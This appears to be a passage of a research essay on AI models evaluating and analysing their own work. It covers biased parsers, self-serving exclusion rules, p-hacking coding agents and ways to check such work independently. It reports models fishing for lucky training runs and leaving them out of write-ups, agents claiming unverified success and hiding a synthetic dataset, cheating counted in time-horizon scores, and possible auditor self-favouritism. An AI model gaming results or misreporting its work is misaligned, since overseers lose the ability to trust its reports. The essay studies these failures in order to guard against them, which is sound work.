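In September 2026 Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own share of the company's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that developers could publish to help outsiders follow how far AI is building its own successors. One is an index of the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February.

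Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages, and placed more than 90% of it at AL3 or above. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, also reports that none of the work was fully autonomous.

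The 26% therefore depends on where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4, and "close direction" shades into "supervision". Suppose that the raters place one in ten collaborative tasks in the "leads" category and one in ten "leads" tasks in the collaborative category. If the two categories together cover 90% of the work, a true "leads" share of 21% would be measured as 26%. If the raters made only the first mistake, a measured share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%.

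February's figure makes a large constant error less likely. The raters reported that Claude led less than 1% of the work then. If they had mistaken one in ten collaborative tasks for Claude-led ones, the figure would have been at least 1%, unless less than a tenth of the work was collaborative. Even a fairly careless rater would have detected a rise from almost nothing to about a quarter, so the increase is more believable than the exact level. An error that grew over the same months could still have exaggerated the increase. For example, if Claude now writes more of the messages and summaries that the raters read, those records may give it a larger role in the work than an engineer's account would.

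Researchers cannot hide the author from a judge here, because the judge has to decide who did the work. They could instead adapt the false-label test by replacing Claude's name with a human colleague's in a sample of records and checking whether the rating of who led the task changes. A change would show that the raters respond to the name. An unchanged rating could still be wrong, and checking it would require someone who knows how the work was done.

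The most direct validation would be for engineers to rate a random sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Engineers may also misjudge their share, but for different reasons than the model. The Reuters and Mint reports on the index mention no such comparison. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. It plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, and monitor figures like this one.

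METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is different from how much of that research AI leads. A model could lead many tasks without saving much time, or speed up a project by doing one small part of it very quickly. METR had extensive access and published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

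## Code, analysis and write-up produced by the model under study

A judge's grades are data, so a sceptical reader can ask for them and regrade a sample. Few readers look at the harness, the rule for leaving out bad runs or the notes behind a summary. Mistakes in these can raise or lower a model's score, and it isn't always obvious which.

### Parsers, retries, exclusions and summaries

A **parser** is the part of a harness that turns a model's text into something a program can count. Suppose the study of false assumptions asks each model to finish with the word CORRECTED or ACCEPTED. Claude corrects 80 of the 100 false assumptions, but it puts the word in bold in ten of those answers, and the parser accepts only plain text. Claude's score drops to 70% if the program counts unreadable answers as failures, and to 78% (70 of 90) if it leaves them out. A rival that never uses bold keeps its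 full score. When a test counts something bad, such as false claims of success, a parser that misses some of them makes a model look more honest than it is.

Requests to a commercial model sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, reporting on an analysis by Epoch AI, attributes large differences in scores between companies that serve the same model partly to rate limits and empty or cut-off responses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GLM-4.6 got around 80% right through some providers and less than 40% through others.

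Suppose that Claude and Gemini each correct 80% of false assumptions, and that 10% of requests to each model return an empty response. If the harness retries Claude's empty responses but counts Gemini's as failures, Claude scores 80% and Gemini 72%. This can happen unintentionally, because an assistant that debugs the harness by running it on Claude will see Claude's error messages and may write the retry rule for those alone. A rule that also retries wrong answers is worse, since one extra attempt raises a model's score from 80% to 96%.

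When someone chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the scores, the rule tends to push the result towards what they hoped for, and the effect can be very large. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated. METR's standard rule, which counts those attempts as failures, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If the model had written the analysis code, it would have been choosing how to count its own cheating.

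Exclusions can also happen by accident. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could run only 477 of 500 SWE-bench problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would have scored between 67% and 71% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

A summary can make a model look better without changing its scores by omitting a failure. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that consulted several automated reviewers while writing two research papers. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

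Some of the largest effects come from settings that nobody would call a mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 7.8% on this logic benchmark in the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each action. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI used settings that keep the reasoning and summarise old context. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% under the official conditions. OpenAI's model is therefore far behind Opus 5 or ahead of it depending on settings that an assistant could change in a few lines of code. The official harness leaves out such aids to test the model alone, but a model that writes a harness and tests it on itself could easily keep whichever settings raise its score.

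### The same model under different rules

In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) kept the tested model fixed and varied the test. GLM-5.2 played a text adventure in which it had to find a hidden site on a limited budget of moves. It could stop at any point and declare the quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. An ordinary program tracked the state of the game, so Bronder could check these declarations without a model judge. A real win ended the game automatically, so every declaration of "complete" was false.

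GLM-5.2 played six winnable games about ten times each, and in 18 of 59 runs it made a false declaration, either claiming success falsely or wrongly giving up. Bronder then added one sentence to the opening text, explaining that only a move naming the right site together with its token completes the quest, and that declaring it complete does nothing. False declarations fell to 0 of 58. An evaluator who had run only the original version could have reported that GLM-5.2 makes false declarations in about 30% of runs.

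Part of the drop came from the model stopping less often. It stopped in 43 of the 59 original runs but in only 10 of the 58 others, where it usually kept trying the winning move until its budget ran out. When it did stop, it made a false declaration in 18 of the 43 original runs and in none of the 10 others. If the sentence had no effect on what the model said when it stopped, ten stops in a row without a false declaration would happen about 0.4% of the time, treating the games as independent. Ten games is a small sample, though, and the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

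The original version seems a fair test, since a model that doesn't know how to win shouldn't announce that it has won, whatever the instructions leave out. But the finding is then about how GLM-5.2 behaves when the rules are unclear, and describing it as a finding about honesty in general overstates it. Whoever writes the opening text makes that choice, and an assistant may make it without mentioning it.

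Bronder's study also contains a real parser fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 translated the player's prose into moves, and it recorded the message "But I do not halt yet" as a decision to stop and declare the quest complete. In a later experiment, 11 of the 256 recorded stops were not clearly the player's decision, and 10 of those 11 were recorded as "complete". This made GLM-5.2 look less honest. The fault also affected some conditions more than others. Of the three narrating voices Bronder compared, the heroic one tied for the highest rate of unfounded or final-sounding claims, at 32% of games. Without the doubtful stops, it had the lowest rate, 23%.

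Claude Fable 5 did the analysis, wrote the code and drafted much of the paper, while Bronder approved each stage and took responsibility for the whole. Separate sessions of Fable 5 audited the work and overturned the lead analyst's claims twice. In a pilot, the lead analyst had reported that the narrator described the remaining budget without distortion in the control condition, but it had read only the first four of about twelve narrations per condition, and the distortion appeared in later ones. The second audit reproduced every headline number with its own parser but found that the lead analyst's parser had two defects and had missed a fabricated figure.

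Another copy of the same model caught these errors, so they were probably lapses rather than errors the model consistently misses. Bronder acknowledges that copies share assumptions and might miss the same things, so models from other families repeated some of the work. One of them, GLM-5.2, re-coded the closing speeches it had written as the player. It agreed with the human judge on 48 of 69 rulings, about the same rate as a second human on a smaller sample. The program had scored the false declarations, so those scores did not depend on this coding.

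### Models as data analysts

P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant. Asher and colleagues tested two coding agents for this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes the experiment. The agents analysed four published political science datasets in which the original studies had found little or no effect. When the researchers asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it misconduct. When the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many statistical models and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where a study's design left more choices open.

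Balani and Panda found that a model can also dismiss a real effect. They gave a model summaries of four kinds of result under four different instructions, and a model judge compared its 480 reports with the correct interpretation. The model got the substance of a genuine effect right in all 30 reports when asked for a neutral description, but wrong in 29 of 30 when asked to be brutally critical, usually by treating the effect as suspect. When asked to look hard for positive signs in a sample too small to settle anything, it mostly declined to claim an effect but called the finding a clean null, which the data could not support either. A model's errors are therefore not always in the direction the instruction encourages.

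Bias can also enter after the analysis is finished. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), an article about OpenAI's Codex, describes an experiment in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis did not change, but the agent left out some of the rules for reaching a verdict.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu ran almost 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). Each AI analyst had to test a fixed hypothesis and estimate a fixed quantity, but chose its own method. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible in the prompt made a modest difference, while encouraging a search for supporting evidence made a large one. The share of analysts who found support was 34 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one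 on one dataset, and 66 points higher on another. An automated auditor rejected a third of the analyses as invalid, which reduced the gap but did not close it.

Analysts disagree even without pressure. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. Their estimates differed, and peer review left the spread almost unchanged. A single analysis by Claude of its own scores is therefore one draw from a range of possible results, and a researcher who runs ten can choose which to report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. If 3 of every 100 agents' analyses show Claude ahead by at least as much as the published analysis does, the m-value is 0.03, and the published lead depends heavily on the choice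 of analysis.

Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that researchers who use models to produce data can adjust prompts, sampling settings or output format until they get the result they want. They propose committing to a plan for the next model, since nobody can tune a prompt on a model that isn't out yet.

### Reports that overstated the work

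Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a better way of training a model, measured against a recent method that neither had seen. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored better by chance. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above that method's average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

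On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI removed the improvements that came from reruns and compared methods at similar running times. Fable 5 claimed an improvement but had not made one. Each model was reporting on its own success while being studied, and both overstated it. Epoch AI's figures are sound because people checked the submissions.

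In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had Claude Code try to improve eleven published algorithms, and it reported success on all of them. Suwannik acknowledges accepting these reports without reading the code line by line or running it elsewhere. Claude Code had instructions to save a script for every attempt, and most of the chosen algorithms were meant to run within 30 seconds, so rerunning the final scripts in a fresh environment would probably have been quick.

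The instructions also told Claude Code to stop as soon as a result beat the published one. This favours errors that exaggerate gains, because a bug that makes a new method look fast ends the experiment, while one that makes it look slow leads to another attempt. The largest gains, from two programs that ran 193 times and more than 1,000 times faster, are unlikely to be luck, but a program that skips part of the work could produce such figures. Suwannik found that Claude Code had misidentified dataset files and used a synthetic dataset without flagging either.

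*The Granularity Gap*, Keough's study of Gemini models, is an example of more extensive checking. Claude wrote the analysis scripts to Keough's specification, and Keough reviewed all the code. Anyone can run the published scripts that recompute 52 of the paper's numbers from the data. These scripts catch copying errors, but Claude wrote them too, so the same wrong formula could appear in both the analysis and the check.

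### Errors any assistant would make

A hasty or overconfident assistant would make most of these errors whichever model the study was about. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a trial in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as a helper did better than teams that left most of the work to it, but no better than teams without it. The findings had nothing to do with ChatGPT, so a double role cannot explain its mistakes.

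Other errors occur only because the assistant is also the subject. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- **Shared habits.** A model may write a parser that expects answers laid out as it would lay them out, and so reject more of a rival's valid answers than its own.
- **Shared beliefs.** A model may build its own mistakes into the code that checks answers, as GPT-5.1 would have done with Python's version rules.
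- **Favouritism.** A model might blame the harness for its own failures more readily than for a rival's, or describe its own failures more gently. This is self-preference applied to code and prose instead of grades.

The first two raise the model's score relative to its rivals even if the model has no motive to do so. A study can contain both general and specific errors, and a single score does not show how much each contributed.

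Bertran and colleagues come closest to showing the specific kind, apparently unintentionally. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as one of their four analysts and as the auditor that decided which analyses counted.

| Analyst | Excluded, neutral prompt | Excluded, strongest encouragement | Excluded, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (also the auditor) | 5% | 48% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
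| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

Under the neutral prompt, the auditor excluded far fewer of its own model's analyses than of any other model's. This may be favouritism, or Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst. Under the strongest encouragement, the auditor excluded more of Sonnet's analyses than of Haiku's, which is evidence against blanket leniency towards its own model. With only one auditor, the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Having a second auditor from another model family review the same analyses would have made that possible.

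*The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments on a related preference, testing whether the coding agents Claude Code and Codex prioritise their own company's models. An agent that does so might pick a judge from its own family when a researcher asks it to build a harness that needs one. But choosing a model is different from writing code that favours one, and none of these studies isolates specific errors in code, analysis or write-up. A direct test may exist elsewhere.

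### An experiment that would separate the two kinds

The experiment needs several assistants and several subjects in every combination. Suppose that researchers collect answers to the 200 questions from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and that people grade all of them by hand. The same three models then act as builders. In 20 separate sessions each, they write a parser, an exclusion rule and the analysis code from one written specification, and every version runs on the same stored answers. The error is the score that a builder's code gives a model, minus the score from the human grades. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

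| Builder | Error in Claude's score | Error in GPT's score | Error in Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| GPT | −5 | −3 | −7 |
| Gemini | −5 | −6 | −4 |

The code lowers the score by an average of six points when builder and subject differ (the general error), but by only three when they are the same, so a model gains three points from the double role. A researcher who used only Claude's code would overstate Claude's lead over Gemini by five points. Two of those points arise because Gemini's answers are harder than Claude's for every builder's code to parse, and the other three because Claude was testing itself. If errors vary independently by about four points from session to session, 60 sessions would be enough to estimate the three-point effect to within about 1.2 points either way.

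To test whether favouritism plays a part, the researchers could tell the builders the models' names in half of the sessions and call the models X, Y and Z in the rest. If hiding the names removes an advantage, the names caused it; otherwise the advantage comes from shared habits or beliefs, or from a builder recognising its own style.

Debugging and write-up need separate tests because the assistant sees the scores during both. The researchers could plant ten faults in a working harness, five that lower scores and five that raise them, and ask each builder to repair it while showing it either its own low score or a rival's. If the faults are equally hard to spot, a fair debugger would find both kinds equally often, whichever score it saw. If Claude repairs more of the score-lowering faults when the low score is its own, it is favouring itself. To test the write-up, the researchers could include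 a serious failure in the results, attribute it to the builder in some sessions and to a rival in others, and compare how often the summary mentions it.

The people who run such an experiment would also have to make choices, such as which faults to plant and what counts as a mention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that its team's known views on self-improving AI could influence the work, and says the team hopes to recruit "adversarial collaborators" for future evaluations. In this experiment, someone who expects a large effect and someone who expects none would agree on the faults and the counting rules before any builder starts.

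## Independent re-implementation

In an independent re-implementation, someone builds a study's apparatus again from its written specification, without seeing the first version or working with its author. Many researchers could do this, while few can test dozens of assistants before each study. If the two versions score an answer differently, at least one is wrong or the specification is unclear. One audit in Bronder's study was partly a re-implementation, because the auditor wrote its own parser, but the auditor was a copy of the model whose work it was checking.

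### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who check software for spacecraft and submarines have long had to decide what makes a checker independent. They distinguish verification, which tests whether software matches its specification, from validation, which tests whether it does what its users need. IEEE (2025) publishes a standard for both, IEEE 1012, now in its 2024 edition. A Malaysian government handbook, JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, cites the 2012 edition when it asks outside checkers for managerial, technical and financial independence. A chapter dealing with NASA's Space Shuttle, the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, defines these terms:

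- **Technical independence** means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools.
- **Managerial independence** means that an organisation outside the development programme decides what to check, how and when, and which problems to raise.
- **Financial independence** means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot stop a check by cutting off the money.

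Suppose that Claude wrote a harness for a study at Anthropic. Several people or models could build the second version:

| Second builder | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Claude session, run by the same engineer | No | No | No |
| A GPT model, run by the same engineer | Mostly | No | No |
| An Anthropic engineer from another team, without Claude | Yes | Partly | No |
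| An outside group with its own money, using Claude | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outside group with its own money, using Gemini | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

An outside organisation removes Anthropic's control over the check, but if its staff build with Claude, they may repeat Claude's mistakes. According to the National Academies chapter, developers and checkers often share tools such as compilers because building a second set would be impractical. The checkers should then run extra tests on those tools to make sure they do not hide errors in the software. The same rule applies to Claude when both builders use it.

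Independence also slows the work down. The US Air Force told the committee that the further the checkers are from the developers, the longer their findings take to arrive.

### Building the apparatus twice

For the study of false assumptions, a re-implementation would have five steps:

1. **Freeze the specification.** The researcher writes down what counts as a correction, what the harness does with an empty response, which runs the analysis leaves out and how it combines the five answers to each question. If the second builder finds a gap, the researcher corrects the document for both versions.
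2. **Have someone else build from it.** This can be a person or a model from another family, who must not see the first version's code or results. A coding agent needs its own folder, and no web access if the first version is public.
3. **Run both versions on the same recorded outputs.** Both score the same 1,000 stored answers. If each version collected new answers, chance differences between the answers would look like differences between the programs.
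4. **Examine every disagreement.** Someone reads each answer that the versions score differently, without knowing which version gave which verdict, and records the cause. Claude should not do this, since it might side with its own code.
5. **Sample the agreements.** The reader also checks a random selection of answers on which the versions agree, because both may be wrong.

Comparing two implementations on the same recorded outputs cannot reveal faults in the code that collected them. If the first harness cut off every answer after 50 words, both versions would receive the shortened answers and agree. The researcher can test the collection code by replacing Claude with a small program that returns scripted responses, some of them empty or very long, and comparing what each harness sends and stores.

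Re-running the original implementation is a weaker check than writing a second one. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of the evaluations that organisations submit, using the same fixed materials, and flag any result outside the reported margin of error. This could expose an invented score or an unusually lucky run. But if the original parser wrongly rejected bold text, the re-run would repeat the error and confirm the wrong score. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that checking a sample reduces but does not remove the conflict of interest in self-evaluation. They also want the sample to include every organisation at least once per cycle, which is possible with a 2% sample only if organisations submit an average of at least 50 evaluations each.

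An independent re-implementation can reveal choices that a re-run would repeat. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and in 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts a public leaderboard of models, found that different implementations of it gave the same model different scores. One possible source of such differences is how a harness determines which option the model chose. As Raza and colleagues explain, it can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, or it can let the model write an answer and extract the choice from the text. The same model can score differently under the two methods even when both are implemented correctly. If a specification left the method open and two builders chose differently, the researcher would discover that the score depended on that choice.

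### How often both versions are wrong

Two versions that make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose that each version misjudges a share *p* of the answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on a share *p*² of them. If the mistakes are related, the share is larger:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two versions' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the versions are wrong on exactly the same answers. The formula comes from scoring each version 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. This score has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying that by ρ gives the amount by which the probability that both are wrong exceeds p².

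If each version misjudges 10% of the 1,000 answers, both are wrong on 1% of the answers when ρ is 0 and on 4.6% when ρ is 0.4. Because the only possible verdicts are "correction" and "no correction", two versions that are both wrong about an answer always give the same verdict.

| ρ | Both versions wrong | Versions disagree | Share of the first version's 100 errors that the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|
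| 0 | 10 answers | 180 answers | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 108 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 36 | 82% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Fewer disagreements therefore do not necessarily mean fewer errors. Two versions that each misjudge 10% of 1,000 answers, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, disagree on 108 answers and are both wrong on 46. Two versions that each misjudge 5.7%, with uncorrelated errors, also disagree on about 108 answers but are both wrong on only three.

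The researcher can tell these cases apart only by checking some of the 892 answers on which the versions agree. A random sample of 100 would contain about five shared errors in the first case. In the second, it would contain none about 70% of the time. If the researcher finds no errors in the sample, there could still be up to about 26 among the 892, at 95% confidence.

### Programs that failed together

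Long before language models existed, engineers tested whether teams working separately make different mistakes. In **N-version programming**, a method for making critical software more reliable, several teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's output. The method depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input. Two early experiments counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could have missed every shared mistake.

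Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a stricter test. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that no common test would filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

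Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students had different backgrounds and worked separately, but some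 parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language models. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

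The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Models from several companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues also measured the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs, the ρ in the formula. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs, a correlation of 1. In 56 the correlation was zero or negative, and only 33 were in between. A correlation of 0.4 in code is therefore better understood as an average over pairs that share a fault and pairs that don't. A researcher with only two versions can't know which kind of pair they have.

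Comparing two programs would still have exposed most of the faults. Of the 1,128 possible pairs, 777 included at least one program that sometimes failed, and in 84% of those the two programs did not fail on identical sets of inputs. Using a different agent for the second program helped somewhat, lowering the share of all pairs with identical failures from 15% to 10%. None of the 11 accepted programs that OpenAI's Codex wrote failed, so using one as the second version would have exposed any fault in the first that the inputs triggered.

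Majority voting also reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. If the programs' mistakes had been unrelated, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting is also less effective than having a person examine every disagreement, as described above, because two faulty programs can outvote a correct one.

Both experiments used one small geometrical problem, and Ron and colleagues had each combination of agent, model and language write the program only once. Their programs failed so rarely that most of the faults would not affect a study with 1,000 answers. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. Shared failures are easier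 to study in evaluations of language models, because parsers and graders often make enough mistakes to measure the overlap.

### Mistakes that different models share

The second builder will often be a language model from another company, because that is much cheaper than hiring a programmer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

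Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since a well-written multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong option that people would choose too. But using models from different companies made surprisingly little difference. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs on Helm, and about seven points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

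These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ describes how often both are wrong. A researcher needs both figures when there are many possible wrong answers, as when two models each write an answer key. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.4, both keys would be wrong on 46 of 1,000 questions. If the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, comparing the keys would expose 18 of those errors and miss 28.

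*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from a measure closer to ρ. In the earlier example, two models each get 80 of 100 questions right and share 15 mistakes. Both are right on 75 questions and both wrong on 15, so their results match on 90% of the questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the results would match on 68%. The measure divides this 22-point excess by the largest possible excess, 32 points, which gives 0.69. For two equally accurate models, the measure equals ρ.

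Goel and colleagues then changed the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. Their reported values therefore cannot be used directly in the formula, but the trend towards more similar mistakes in more capable models is still informative. Shared ancestry within a company cannot fully explain this trend, because they compared each model only with models from other developers.

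The judges' bias could reverse a ranking. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was in fact more accurate.

Newer models have surpassed those in both studies. If the trend has continued, current models make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them. Suppose that the error rate falls from 10% to 2% while ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Two versions would then both be wrong on 1.4% of the answers instead of 4.6%. A second version would be less necessary because the first would have fewer errors, but it would also be less informative because comparing the two would miss 71% of the first version's errors instead of 46%.

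*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses several models to check questions as it writes them. The questions test how well models interpret data that change over time, such as heart recordings and share prices. A generator model writes templates, which are short programs that produce questions and calculate the answers. The system runs each template to see whether it works, and then a verifier model reviews its content. Finally, models of different abilities answer the questions, and the system discards a template if the weaker models do better than the stronger ones. Gwiazda and colleagues also pool judgements from several models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. A correct template costs about $0.09 to write and check.

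The verifier reviews the generator's work instead of re-implementing it, so it may accept a plausible mistake that it would not have made itself. Comparing weaker and stronger models also misses any mistake that the generator shares with the strongest models, because those models score well by repeating it. The system keeps templates on which every model does badly, and these could include questions with wrong answers as well as hard questions. A model from another family could catch some of these errors by writing its own program to calculate each answer from the question and the data alone.

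### A mistake in the specification

Both versions follow the same specification, so any mistake in it affects both. Suppose the researcher's written rule counts a correction only if it comes in the first sentence of the answer. In 30 of the 1,000 answers, Claude answers the question first and corrects the false assumption afterwards. Both versions mark these 30 as failures, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. If each version also misjudges 10% of the other 970 answers, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten of the 970 as well as on the 30. More careful implementation could reduce the ten but not the 30, because those errors come from the rule itself.

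An unclear specification does less damage if the builders interpret it differently. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification did not say which of two equivalent angles a program should compare with a limit. The reference program used one angle, and some programs by a Gemini model used the other. Because of rounding, their results sometimes differed, which led Ron and colleagues to the ambiguity. If every builder had chosen the same angle, comparing the programs would not have revealed the ambiguity. Two models from one family are probably more likely to make the same choice than a model and a person.

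It is hard to say how many shared mistakes come from specifications. Ron and colleagues attribute most of their errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the faults they describe are mainly coding mistakes. Knight and Leveson blamed none of their shared faults on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. The Shape of Code states that its author knows of no published study of how much a shared specification contributes.

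The obvious remedy is to write the specification twice as well. Knight and Leveson describe a project whose engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three different languages, so their independence was "syntactic only". Mathematical methods can't check a rule about correcting false assumptions, but two people could each write their own version of the rule from the research question and apply it by hand to the same 30 answers. Where they disagreed, they would have to settle what the study is measuring before anyone wrote code.

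If Claude wrote the harness from a vague request, the researcher may ask Claude to describe what the code does and then use the description as the specification. This shortcut is especially risky when Claude is also the object of the study. Any mistake that Claude describes accurately becomes a requirement, and the second builder will reproduce it. Even with a good specification, re-implementation can only check that the code meets it, so two correct versions of a test that measures the wrong thing would still agree.

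### A compiler that helped build itself

Programmers faced a version of the double role long before language models. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and people often write a compiler in its own language and use an older version to compile the new one. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how someone could exploit this. A tampered compiler could add a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program, and add the same tampering to every new compiler it produced, while the source code of both programs showed no sign of it.

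The security researcher David Wheeler later developed a check called **diverse double-compiling**. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a different compiler. The resulting program should behave exactly like the suspect compiler, although its executable code will differ. The checker then uses this program to compile the same source code. If the suspect compiler was built from that source with itself, and compiling always gives the same output, the final executable should match the suspect's bit for bit. If they match, the suspect executable is faithful to its source code, unless the other compiler contains the same tampering.

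The other compiler can be slow and even buggy, as long as it compiles this one program correctly and doesn't share the tampering. Similarly, a model from another family that is less capable than Claude can be a useful second builder if it can follow the specification and makes different mistakes, although its own errors will give the researcher more disagreements to read.

Language models do not write identical programs from identical instructions, so researchers have to compare the verdicts of two harnesses instead of comparing their code bit for bit. This check is much weaker than a bit-for-bit comparison, because two harnesses that agree on 1,000 answers may differ on the next one. Wheeler's method can show that a compiler matches its source code, but someone still has to read the source code to know that it is harmless. Similarly, when two harnesses agree, someone still has to read the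 specification, though it may be only a few pages long.

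## Held-out verification

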